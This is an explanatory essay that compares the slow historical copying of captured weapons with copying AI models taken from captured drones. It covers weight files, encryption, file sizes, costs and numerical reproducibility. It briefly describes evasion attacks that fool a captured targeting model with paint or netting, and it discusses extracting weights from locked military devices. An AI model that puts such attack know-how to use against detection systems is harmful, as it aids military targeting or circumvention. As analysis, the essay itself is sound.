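# Why copying captured weapons is a poor guide to copying captured AI models

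## What does it mean to capture an AI model?

Capturing an AI model means obtaining a trained neural network, such as one that finds trucks in camera images, by capturing the machine that runs it. Armies have always taken, studied and reused one another's equipment, and the law of armed conflict broadly allows this. Neural networks have been among the captured equipment since weapons began to carry them across front lines, above all in Ukraine. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study that draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024.

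Suppose one such drone crashes on the enemy's side of the line and its warhead does not go off. The computer behind the camera still works, and by evening an enemy technician has it.

The Ukrainian modules that CSIS describes usually consist of a chip with software on it, sometimes with a camera attached, and most are smaller than a bar of soap. For one Russian drone, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) lists a high-resolution camera, a laser rangefinder, a drive of more than 100 gigabytes and a Jetson module, a compact computer that Nvidia makes for robots and machine vision. The Jetson Orin is a commodity chip, meaning a processor sold openly for general use. The news site The Insider puts its price at several hundred dollars and reports that Nvidia denies selling it in Russia but admits that resellers offer it widely. Militarnyi's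 *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports the same module in several Russian drones and a cruise missile. So the technician can order another computer like the captured one.

### What the computer holds

The item that matters most here is a file of numbers. A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers that reach it, multiplies each one by a number of its own, adds everything up and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

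output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

In the first layer, the x's are the brightness values of pixels, and in later layers they are the previous layer's outputs. The w's and b are the weights, the learned numbers that, together with the network's layout, determine how the network behaves. Engineers often call b a bias and count it among the weights. A single layer that connects 100 inputs to 50 units has 100 × 50 + 50 = 5,050 weights, and a network that recognises vehicles in video usually has millions.

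On its own, the file is a very long string of numbers. To use it, a computer also needs the network's architecture, which specifies how many units each layer has, which feeds which, and what function each unit applies. Without the architecture, nobody knows which number multiplies which input.

The weights come from training. Developers show the network labelled examples, such as thousands of aerial pictures with a box drawn round every vehicle. A formula called the loss function scores how far the network's answers are from the labels. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats this until the score stops improving. Running the finished network on new input is called inference, which does not change the weights. A drone on its way to a target is normally only doing inference, so it does not need to carry the pictures its network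 was trained on. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, for instance, lets vetted firms train their models on selected footage inside a protected environment, so even the firm that builds the module does not take the footage away.

A model's weights are harder to interpret than ordinary program code. A programmer writes code as instructions that a patient reader can follow, such as "if the height falls below twenty metres, climb". Nobody wrote the weights, and no entry in the file corresponds to "tanks have tracks". Whatever the network has learned about tanks is spread across a great many numbers that mean nothing individually. A captor can still copy the model perfectly without understanding any of it, which is much harder to do with a machine that has to be rebuilt out of metal.

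The weights come with material that people can read. This includes the software that passes camera frames to the network and converts its outputs into steering commands. Some of that software may already be public. For example, the Ukrainian company ZIR System builds on ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. There is usually also a list of the categories that the network distinguishes, which immediately shows what the drone was looking for. Militarnyi reports that Ukrainian specialists who opened an unencrypted module from a Russian Molniya drone could tell that its makers had trained it to recognise parts of petrol stations.

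Some drones also carry maps. Long-range Ukrainian drones follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints and compare sensor readings with satellite and terrain data loaded before take-off. Ukrainian military intelligence thinks the Russian V2U drone, which has a single satellite-navigation module, navigates in a similar way, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*.

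Finally, a developer can encrypt the weights and the software, scrambling them so that only someone with a short secret, the key, can restore them. But the drone has to read its own weights to use them, so the key, or some means of getting it, has to be on board when the drone flies. A simpler lock is a code that the pilot enters. VGI-9, a targeting system that Ukrainian units use widely, requires a PIN before each mission. A captor without the PIN cannot switch the targeting on, but the PIN may not prevent them from reading the system's files.

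### Why the model travels with the weapon

Keeping the model at home and sending the drone only commands would protect the model from capture, but a strike drone can rarely count on the necessary connection. Companies that sell access to large language models use roughly this arrangement, in which customers send questions over the internet but never receive the weights.

Jamming is the main reason to run a model on the drone itself. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot tends to lose the drone during its final approach. A belt of jamming some 60 kilometres wide along the border targets long-range drones. Hills and buildings also block the signal. Even a working link may be too slow. CSIS puts the delay between drone and pilot at two to three seconds, in which time a truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres.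 A model on board doesn't depend on a link to the pilot and can react to each camera frame as it arrives.

In interviews with CSIS, officers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the product, said that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the technology was still raw and its performance on short-range drones mediocre. Both armies also fly drones that trail an optical fibre back to the pilot. Jammers can't disrupt that link, and because the pilot keeps control to the end, these drones can work without an AI model, in which case there is none to capture.

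Civilian devices carry models for related reasons. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a paper on recovering weights from measurements of a chip's power use, lists smart cameras and autonomous vehicles alongside drones. Companies put models on such devices to cut delay, to keep them working when the connection drops, and to avoid sending users' private data to a remote server. As in war, whoever has the device then also has the model.

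How much AI a captured weapon contains depends on what the system does and where its parts are kept. In last-mile homing, the pilot chooses the target and the software only has to track that patch of the image until impact. A drone that chooses its own target must also carry learned categories of targets. Samuel White, a researcher in military law, points out in the Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* (2026) that many military AI systems depend on remote servers and on data that their owners keep updating, so a captured vehicle may hold only a fraction of what makes the system work. He adds that whoever seizes a server may get a whole set of models without capturing a weapon.

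### What the captor wants from it

The technician's superiors may want any of four things, and each calls for different work.

The captors may want a working copy of the model to guide their own drones. For the large models behind chatbots, the research organisation RAND (2024) found that someone who has stolen the weights still needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. RAND was writing about models that fill terabytes and reportedly cost $78 million or more to train. A drone's network is tiny by comparison, so it is easier to run but less valuable. Unlike a chatbot, it must also be connected to a camera and a flight controller before it can hit anything.

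They may want to understand what the system looks for, at what range it locks on, and what it does when it loses sight of the target. Reverse engineering means working out from a finished object how it functions or how to make another. They can answer some of these questions in an afternoon by reading the readable files. The network itself is harder to understand, though not impossible. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that access to weights can also reveal some of the new techniques used to create them.

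A captor who only wants to defeat the model doesn't need to copy it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's official vocabulary for attacks on AI, describes the evasion attack, in which someone alters an input so that it still looks much like the original but the model gets it wrong. On a battlefield the alteration might be paint, netting or a panel on a turret. An attacker with black-box access can submit inputs and see the outputs. A captor may have this access even if the weights stay encrypted, as long as the drone still runs. They could park a tank under a net, point the drone's camera at it and see whether the software marks it. White-box access usually means having the weights and architecture, which let the captor calculate which alteration will work instead of guessing. The definition in *Adversarial Machine Learning* also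 includes knowledge of the training data, so most captors would count as "gray-box" attackers, somewhere in between. Either way, the advantage lasts only until the other side changes its model.

The most ambitious aim is to improve the captured model. A captor might fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own pictures, or move it to a very different weapon. White expects such changes to increase a captured model's military value, perhaps enormously. But fine-tuning takes data and people who know how to train networks, and building a better successor takes much more of both.

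Histories of captured hardware tend to group these aims together as "exploitation," which covers studying captured equipment for any advantage. White's precedents include tanks that an army repairs and sends back into battle, radars that engineers take apart, cipher machines recovered in the Second World War, and aircraft and missiles studied in the Cold War. The cipher machines were valuable because they helped to read enemy messages, and nobody needed to put them into production. Repairing a captured tank gives an army one more tank but not the ability to build others. Counting all of these cases as successes makes capture look far more useful than counting only those in which a factory soon turned out equal copies.

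### The two expectations

The disagreement is mostly about how much a working copy helps a rival. One side reasons from the history of captured hardware, which has seldom let a rival catch up quickly because the finished object did not show how its makers had produced it. On this view, a captured drone is a loss and sometimes an embarrassment, but the owner keeps the lead for years.

An adversary that captures an AI model has the file containing its weights. The adversary can copy this file in seconds without error, the thousandth copy costs no more than the first, and the computer needed to run the model can be bought. The adversary does not need to rediscover how the developers trained the network, just as someone can copy a photograph without learning to use the camera.

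CSIS finds that in Ukraine, rivals can replicate drone hardware within weeks, and that the AI software slows them down because its makers encrypt it. If that is right, hardware is now the easy part to copy, and the software's protection depends more on a secret key than on anything hard to manufacture. But the finding is about well-protected modules, and the Molniya module had no encryption.

Writers also disagree about what the file contains. White likens capturing a model to acquiring an institution's experience, because the weights sum up years of observation and adjustment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead treat the weights as a discrete digital object that an owner can isolate and guard, while the know-how behind them is scattered across code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. If White is right, the captor gains some of the developers' skill along with their product.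 On the second view, the captor has the product but must find the skill elsewhere, as captors of hardware usually had to.

Neither expectation can be judged as a whole, because making a useful copy from a captured drone involves different kinds of problems. The captor has to get the weights off a locked device, run them on another machine, and keep them accurate after the enemy has repainted its vehicles. Some of these problems have close counterparts in the history of copied weapons and some have none, so the comparison has to take them one at a time, starting with those that delayed the people who copied hardware.

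## Why did copying captured weapons take years?

An army can learn a lot from a captured weapon without building one, as American analysts did from the MiG-25 fighter that a Soviet defector flew to Japan in 1976. Copying a weapon takes much more work, because the copier needs factories that can make it repeatedly. The captured weapon is only a product of the original factories, so the copier has to work out again almost everything those factories did to make it.

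### The Tu-4

In 1944 several American B-29 bombers came down on Soviet territory during the air campaign against Japan. The Soviet Union was still neutral in that war, so it interned the aircraft, and then it refused to return them. Three could still fly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes Stalin as distressed that his air force had nothing like the B-29. He was also unhappy with the designer Andrei Tupolev, whose own long-range bomber was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. In June 1945 Stalin ordered Tupolev to copy the B-29 and put the copy into production, with the whole of Soviet government and industry behind the project.

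Tupolev's engineers took one bomber apart and kept another whole to check their work against. Pilots used a third for flight tests and training.

Sheet metal caused trouble almost at once. The B-29's aluminium skin had a standard thickness of a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres). Soviet mills rolled metric sheet and, according to Bayou Renaissance Man's *A compelling story from aviation history* (2014), a blog account of the project, could not produce that thickness. Using the nearest metric size risked making panels too heavy or too weak. Suppose a mill offers sheets of 1.5 and 1.8 millimetres. The thicker sheet makes a panel 13 percent heavier. The thinner one makes it 5.5 percent lighter, but it buckles at a load about 16 percent lower, because a flat panel's buckling load rises with the cube of its thickness. Choosing between them requires knowing the load on each panel. The American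 designers had calculated those loads, but nobody could recover their calculations by examining the aluminium.

Tupolev's engineers therefore had to redo much of the design. They used skins 0.8 to 1.8 millimetres thick, according to Mike's Research's *Soviet Tupolev Tu-4 Bomber* (2023), a page on an enthusiast's website, and they cut the official Soviet strength margins to avoid still more redesign. The prototype was only about 340 kilograms heavier than a B-29, or less than 1 percent. The popular accounts agree about the skin but not about how far the rest of the conversion went. According to Mike's Research, the engineers converted everything to metric units, even the bolts, but according to the blog, Tupolev ruled that out early on as too slow.

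The engineers replaced or redesigned some parts instead of copying them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that they gave up on the American engine and fitted a Soviet one, the ASh-73TK, though they kept the B-29's turbocompressor and its heat-resistant bearings. They redesigned the gun turrets for a heavier Soviet cannon and chose a different radio. They also had to replace the device that identifies an aircraft to friendly radar, since a copy would have identified the bomber as American.

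About 900 factories and research institutes took part. Mike's Research puts the number of drawings at 105,000, while Bayou Renaissance Man puts it at 40,000, made by a thousand draftsmen. At the worst times workers had one day off a month, and they feared that a colleague would report any deviation from the original to the police. Engineers needed a high-ranking general's permission to use Soviet parachutes. Tupolev also had to overrule suppliers whose existing products were sometimes better than the American ones. Fear explains much of this strictness, but it also had a practical reason, because engineers who don't know why a part has its shape can't tell which changes to it are safe.

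The first Soviet copy of the B-29 flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after the order. CBS News reports historians as saying that Soviet engineers replicated the bomber in just two years, but that figure covers only the time to a flying aircraft. The copy, named the Tu-4, entered service in 1949, four years after the order, and Soviet factories had built 847 by 1952.

The B-29 entered combat in June 1944 and was ageing by 1949, when the United States had the much larger B-36 in service and was testing a jet bomber. British jet fighter pilots had practised attacking B-29s in 1948 to prepare for the Tu-4. From late 1951, Soviet-built MiG-15 jets in Korea forced B-29s to give up daylight raids. The Soviet air force began replacing the Tu-4 with a Soviet jet in 1954. The copy was still worth having, because it could reach Chicago or Los Angeles on a one-way flight and the work taught Soviet industry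 to make alloys it had not made before. But Tupolev needed four years even with three flyable originals, Stalin's backing and first call on the national economy, and few copiers of a complicated weapon will have better conditions.

### Materials, machine tools and parts

Laboratories can usually find out what a captured alloy contains, but its strength also depends on how the mill cast it, how fast it cooled and how often it was reheated. Different treatments of the same mixture produce very different metals, so copiers may still have to find the right treatment by trial and error, even after measuring the captured metal's properties.

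Even a weapon's original maker can lose the knowledge needed to produce it. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the military technology scholars Gilli and Gilli describe how the United States struggled to replace a warhead material code-named Fogbank. It had made the material in the 1980s, but few records of the process survived and nearly all the experts had left. Replacing it took ten years and more than $90 million, even though the United States was better placed than a captor would be, with some surviving records and experts as well as warheads containing the finished material.

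A country may also lack the machine tools needed to make a copy. During the Cold War, the John Walker spy ring helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers. Making them required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviets had, so the information was of little use until they could get such machines.

A finished part also doesn't show its tolerance, the amount by which its dimensions may vary. If a captured shaft measures 20.02 millimetres, the drawing may have allowed anything from 20.00 to 20.05, or almost no variation at all. A copier who sets the tolerance too loose gets a machine that fails, and one who sets it too tight pays for unnecessary precision. Measuring several specimens helps if they are the same version. Tupolev's B-29s were different versions from two production lines, so a difference between them could be manufacturing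 variation or a deliberate change. A wrong guess can seriously degrade a modern weapon. On a stealth aircraft, three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface are enough to spoil its low visibility to radar.

A copier also has to replace the original manufacturer's suppliers. An aircraft manufacturer buys most of its parts from other firms, each with its own materials, machines and habits. The Soviets needed the 900 factories and institutes largely for this reason. The copier must also make the parts work together, which engineers call integration. Mauro Gilli told Gady, a journalist at the magazine The Diplomat, that a perfect component may corrode faster than expected because of the metal in the component beside it.

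*The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research* (Cheung, 2014) also identifies precision manufacturing as a major bottleneck, a step that copiers cannot skip and that sets their pace. It reports that China had built a large system for collecting and studying foreign technology, with around 400 analysis centres and 50,000 staff in 2006, but still had difficulty turning what it learned into finished products.

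### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Even with the right alloys, the right machines and the original drawings, a copier lacks some of the original makers' skill. This skill is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down. They learn it by practice or from someone who already has it. The standard example is riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a manual.

The classic study of tacit knowledge in a laboratory is about the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Others had failed to make one because electricity tends to jump through dense gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

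Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited the North American laboratories where the technique came from. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although a good deal was in print and several people had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Two respondents said they had tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and that both attempts failed.

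Rivalry was part of the problem, since some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. But often the builders did not know what made their laser work. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised only from experience that another group's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer that everyone then thought unimportant. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy did not work, and they gave up after failing to find out why.

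One British laboratory received equations for the curved profile of the laser's electrodes, the shaped pieces of metal on either side of the gas. It had been led to think the machining had to be very exact, and found the job impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. An engineer who captured a laser with finely machined electrodes would have spent months trying to match them, because examining them would not have shown that rougher ones also worked.

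Collins warned that he had picked a case that suited his argument. The field was new, so its skills had not yet become part of ordinary training. The TEA laser was also simple enough to reinvent, and one French and one British laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with one version of it. A strong laboratory could evidently make up for missing instructions by working things out itself, which is harder to do with a bomber.

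A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), first published with Graham Spinardi in 1995, applies the idea to nuclear weapons. Before the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, the basic physics of the atomic bomb seemed so well understood that its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that roughly six theoretical physicists might solve the design problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. Much of their work was practical, such as shaping plutonium and casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

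The Soviet Union then tried to copy the plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had helped to design it, passed Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram in 1945. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, first asked for 70 people. Officials asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. The team tested its bomb in 1949, having taken slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent theirs. Khariton later said that his scientists and engineers had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

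This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Soviets also had to build an entire atomic industry in those four years, and nobody knows how much of the time that took. Khariton had good reason to stress his own team's labour over the spies' contribution. Britain took five years even though it could draw on scientists who had been at Los Alamos. Almost every country that tried seems to have succeeded with its first test, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as evidence against their argument. The spies did save the Soviets some work, because their information made the team confident enough to pursue fewer approaches at once.

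MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. They said that a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried and failed to write a secret textbook of the craft. Production engineers working on one warhead tried several instruments to check whether a metal surface was clean enough to bond, and none did as well as a person looking at it. The designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests at the time, and a ban looks more dangerous if weapons depend on experienced judgement. That is a reason to discount what they said about judgement, but it matters less for the evidence about the instruments.

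### Testing

Weapon makers go through many failed versions before they have one that works. They know which cheaper alloy cracked and which valve froze, so they can avoid those mistakes. A captor sees only the working version and may repeat them.

No copy of a complicated machine is exact, so the copy needs its own testing even though the original has already passed. Once Tupolev changed the skin and the engine, he had an aircraft that nobody had flown, and its test flights brought engine and propeller failures that led to more changes. The Chinese copy of Russia's Su-27 fighter had engines that reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the original. A more advanced Chinese engine exploded on the ground in 2015, and Gilli and Gilli quote a source who said that engineers had still not found the main cause three years later.

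Calculation can replace only part of this. Weapons designers had the world's fastest computers but still considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosive yield was within 25 percent of it.

### Has copying become harder?

The economist Alexander Gerschenkron argued that latecomers enjoy an "advantage of backwardness", because they can borrow technology that the leaders had to invent. Gilli and Gilli think that in weapons this advantage has shrunk greatly since the late nineteenth century. It requires that a latecomer can use foreign know-how without first building a whole new industry, and that the know-how can spread between countries. They argue that the rising complexity of weapons has undermined both conditions. A country's absorptive capacity is the laboratories, factories and skills it needs before it can use foreign technology. Gilli and Gilli argue that these have become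 so specialised that a good car industry no longer helps much in building fighters.

Combat aircraft have become far more complex by several simple counts. They had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 had 1.7 million and the F-35 had 5.6 million. About fifty engineers designed the F-117 stealth aircraft, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35.

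The number of parts matters because parts can interfere with one another. A weapon with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, which is about 125,000 pairs for 500 parts and about 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs never affect each other, so these figures are only an upper limit on the interactions between pairs, but they show why the difficulty can grow much faster than the number of parts.

Their first case is the Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906 that made every earlier one obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the new design, but Germany still produced comparable ships within three to five years. By 1910 or 1911 German firms were making good turbines on their own. Krupp's six-inch armour stopped shells about as well as eight inches of a British competitor's. At the Battle of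 Jutland in 1916, the two fleets hit their targets at nearly the same rate.

In the other case, China set out in the late 1990s to build a stealth fighter to rival the American F-22. It had far more help than Germany had. Hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters, and China also obtained the wreck of an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. The resulting aircraft, the J-20, entered service in 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judge it inferior to the F-22 in its stealth, its engines and probably its electronics. They put China's cost saving at 14 to 20 percent, but the prices they cite, $100 to $120 million for the J-20 against $143 million for the F-22, give a saving of 16 to 30 percent, which is still modest.

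Complexity may not explain all of this contrast. Germany in 1906 was already a world leader in steel and chemicals, as Gilli and Gilli point out, and it used both. China in the 1990s had experience only with Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s, and it probably took longer partly because it started so far behind. Since 2018, when the article's account ends, China has put the J-20 into large-scale production with Chinese-made engines, so copying was slow but did not fail.

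In *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), Gilli and Gilli replied to two critics in the journal that had published their article. One of them, Michael Horowitz, was among the scholars the article had set out to refute. He had written that military technology could become "lootable" as it came to share more with commercial products, and that armies might then reverse engineer one another's systems quickly. In their article, Gilli and Gilli answer that the hardest parts of a modern weapon, such as stealth coatings, have no commercial equivalent. This is a good answer for stealth fighters, but it is much less convincing for a weapon built mostly from parts that anyone can buy.

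The objection they heard most often came from political scientists, who thought a determined government would find a way. Mauro Gilli told Gady that some skills take years to learn however much a government wants them, and that China had spent more than $20 billion on engines in a decade without mastering them. Gady pointed out that a rival may not need to match an expensive weapon if a cheap missile can destroy it. Gilli agreed that this was a valid objection but noted that China was building aircraft carriers and fighters as well as missiles.

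Cheung is more positive about imitation. He finds that important parts of China's defence industry caught up by one to two generations from the 1990s onwards. But this progress came mainly from the access China gained to Soviet arms factories, scientists and engineers when the Soviet Union collapsed, which fits the argument about tacit knowledge fairly well.

### Stolen designs and software

Stealing design files ought to be easier than working backwards from wreckage, but the thief must still make the weapon. Gilli and Gilli agree that stolen designs help, but Mauro Gilli told Gady that they may be out of date, leave out details that the original engineers took for granted, or contain instructions that look wrong to anyone who doesn't know the reason for them. They may also omit how to fit the parts together or produce the materials.

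3D printing comes closer to copying a weapon from a file. Andrea Gilli conceded to Gady that it might make some components easier to reproduce, because the file contains the technical details and the machine is standard. But he thought the gain would be small, since printers could not make the most demanding parts or a complete engine or radar.

Gilli and Gilli discuss software at length, nearly always as a reason why imitation has become harder. They note that software causes most of the delays in advanced weapons, and that it is harder to understand from the outside than a wing, because its behaviour doesn't follow from visible physical laws. They have little information about the J-20's radar software, so they infer that it is poor from reported faults in the simpler software that controls the aircraft's flight. In each of these examples, China has to write its own programs for its own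 aircraft.

They do not examine the case of a rival who obtains the finished program and runs it unchanged on the same type of computer. This rival would not need to match alloys or guess tolerances. A fighter's program would be little help to a rival who lacks the sensors and engines it was written for. The argument therefore covers software that only works inside one complicated machine. It is much less clear that it covers software for a machine the rival can easily buy or build.

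Gilli and Gilli say little about artificial intelligence itself. They expect countries to need heavy investment and much trial and error to build it into weapons, and they leave open whether new ways of producing things will change how imitation works.

The table lists the obstacles that delayed copiers of hardware.

| Obstacle | What the captor can see | What the captor still has to find or build | Example |
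|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | What the metal or compound contains | How to process it | Fogbank, ten years to make again |
| Machine tools and tolerances | The dimensions of one specimen | Machines accurate enough, and how much variation is safe | Soviet submarine propellers |
| Supplied parts | Each part in place | The factories that make them | 900 factories and institutes for the Tu-4 |
| Integration | Parts that work together | Why they do, and what will go wrong after a change | New gun turrets and engine on the Tu-4 |
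| Tacit knowledge | The result of skilled work | People who have the skill | TEA lasers that nobody built from papers alone |
| Testing | The version that passed | The failures behind it, and tests of the copy | Chinese fighter engines |

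## What does a copy of the weights contain, and what stays behind?

A turbine blade from a captured jet engine does not show how the foundry cast and cooled the metal, so anyone who wants to make another has to learn that process first.

A model's weights are numbers, and any disk or memory card that holds the same numbers in the same order holds the same model. Training may have taken years of work and a great deal of computing to produce those numbers, but someone who reads them out of a captured device gets the result without repeating the training or knowing how it was done.

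Stealing the weights can save a copier the great expense of training. RAND cites estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor working for a year), and that Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million to train. Someone who stole the weights of such a model could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). China's savings on the J-20 fighter were modest by comparison, even after large-scale theft of American designs.

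### How large the file is

The size of the file follows from the number of parameters, meaning all the weights including biases, and the number of bits that store each one. A byte has eight bits, so:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A drone's detector might have 3 million parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 3 megabytes, about as much as a photograph from a phone. A language model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. A model with 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1 terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, sending these files would take about a quarter of a second, five minutes and 22 hours, respectively.

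Real files are usually somewhat larger than the formula predicts. The smallest detector in the YOLO26 family has 2.4 million parameters, so with 8-bit weights the formula gives 2.4 megabytes, but the model takes up 3.2 megabytes according to *YOLO26-Detection*, a product page from the chipmaker Qualcomm. Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot has released openly, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits the formula gives 1.4 terabytes, but Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reports a download of 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot stores most of the model at 4 bits and keeps some parts at higher precision. *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, the web page of a converted version, lists those parts. The file also holds scale factors, which the computer needs to turn the small stored numbers back into weights.

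RAND considers size some protection for the largest models, because an owner is more likely to notice terabytes leaving its servers. That protection doesn't apply to a drone's model, which is small and stored on a device the captor already has.

### What each further copy costs

Suppose a copier pays F once, to get to the point of being able to make copies, and then m for each copy. The total for n copies is:

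total cost = F + n × m

For a copied weapon, both F and m are large. F covers the research, machine tools, suppliers and testing that a factory needs before it can build the weapon, and m covers the materials, parts and labour for each copy. For weights, F is the cost of extraction, and m is the cost of writing a file to a memory card, which is close to zero. The table uses invented figures to compare a missile with a model.

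| What the copier wants | Copied missile (F = $200 million, m = $500,000) | Copied weights (F = $200,000, m ≈ 0) |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | $200.5 million | $200,000 |
| A thousand copies | $700 million | $200,000 |
| A thousand more for an ally | $500 million more | Almost nothing more |
| The ability for the ally to make its own | Much of F again | Almost nothing more |

Spending $200 million to learn how to build a missile makes little sense if a country wants only one, so countries normally start copying only when they want many. Extracting a model's weights costs the same whether an army wants one copy or a thousand, so it may be worthwhile even for a small army with few drones.

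Weapons and model weights differ even more when they are shared with an ally. Missiles sent to an ally leave the sender's own stock, and an ally that wants to build them needs factories and people with the necessary tacit knowledge. A sender that shares a weights file keeps its own copy, and the ally can make as many copies as the sender can and pass the file on without asking.

F varies greatly between devices. Extraction may take an afternoon for an unencrypted module like the one from the Russian Molniya drone, while a laboratory could spend months on a well-locked device and never recover its contents. F also covers only one version of the model. If the owner changes the weights and the key, the captor has to extract them again, although this may be faster the second time.

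A copier can make as many copies of the weights as it likes, but it still has to build or buy each drone's airframe, motors, camera, computer and warhead, and each of these has its own m. If these parts cost $2,000 per drone, a thousand drones with the copied model cost $200,000 + 1,000 × $2,000 = $2.2 million. The model then accounts for $200 of each drone's cost, or only $20 if the copier builds ten thousand. Obtaining the hardware is manageable for small drones, whose hardware rivals in Ukraine replicate within weeks, according to CSIS. It would be much harder for a stealth fighter, because the copier would still have to build or buy the aircraft.

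### How perfect a "perfect copy" is

A captor can copy a file far more exactly than anyone has copied an aircraft, and can check the copy with a checksum, a short code that a program calculates from all the bits in a file. If the original and the copy give the same code, they are identical for every practical purpose. A copy of a copy is also as good as the original.

Identical weights do not guarantee identical outputs, however. Computers usually store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions matters. If a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A network does millions of additions for each image, and different chips and software libraries do them in different orders.

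Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, measured the effect with a small image classifier on Raspberry Pi computers. When they changed only the software that does the arithmetic, on the same board, the outputs changed for all 1,000 test images, but the network still put every image in the same category. After they converted the network to 8-bit whole numbers, which these processors add without rounding, the outputs were identical to the last bit on all four boards and with both kinds of software. The experiments used ordinary ARM processors, not the graphics processors that usually run networks on a Jetson.

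Larger differences appear between makers of AI chips. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, assembled 100,000 artificial models from pieces of real ones and ran them on five makers' hardware, counting outputs as equal if they differed by less than a small tolerance. AMD's chip gave outputs equal to Nvidia's in 99.8 percent of cases, Intel's in 99.6 percent, Huawei's in 95 percent and Apple's in 86 percent. Artificial models with random inputs are a harsher test than a working detector, so a copier would probably see fewer differences.

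Whether a small difference matters depends on how sure the network is. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes this point about AI that reads medical images, and it applies equally to AI that identifies vehicles. If a network gives "truck" a score of 0.95 and "bush" 0.03, a change in the fourth decimal place does not change the label. If the scores are 0.4002 and 0.4001, the same change can switch the label from "truck" to "bush". Language models are more sensitive, because each word they produce depends on the words before it. *The Integer Alibi* (2026), a paper on 8-bit language models, cites an experiment in which changing the number and type of graphics processors materially changed a model's answers, even though the model always chose its most likely next word.

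Compression usually affects a detector more than a change of chip does. Developers normally train a network with 16 or 32 bits per weight, then round the weights to 8 bits so that it runs faster on a small device. This rounding is called quantisation. Eight bits allow only 256 values. If neighbouring values are 1/128 apart, weights of 0.1234 and 0.1270 both become 0.125, and nobody can recover the original weights from the rounded file alone.

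Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues did this to a network that finds ships in satellite images (*AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, 2026). Its average precision, a standard score for detectors, fell from 86.1 to 81.4 percent, and the number of ships it missed in the test images rose from 267 to 394. The smaller network still picked out most of these ships but gave them confidence scores below the cut-off for reporting. Lowering the cut-off from 0.30 to 0.10 recovered most of them but caused more false alarms.

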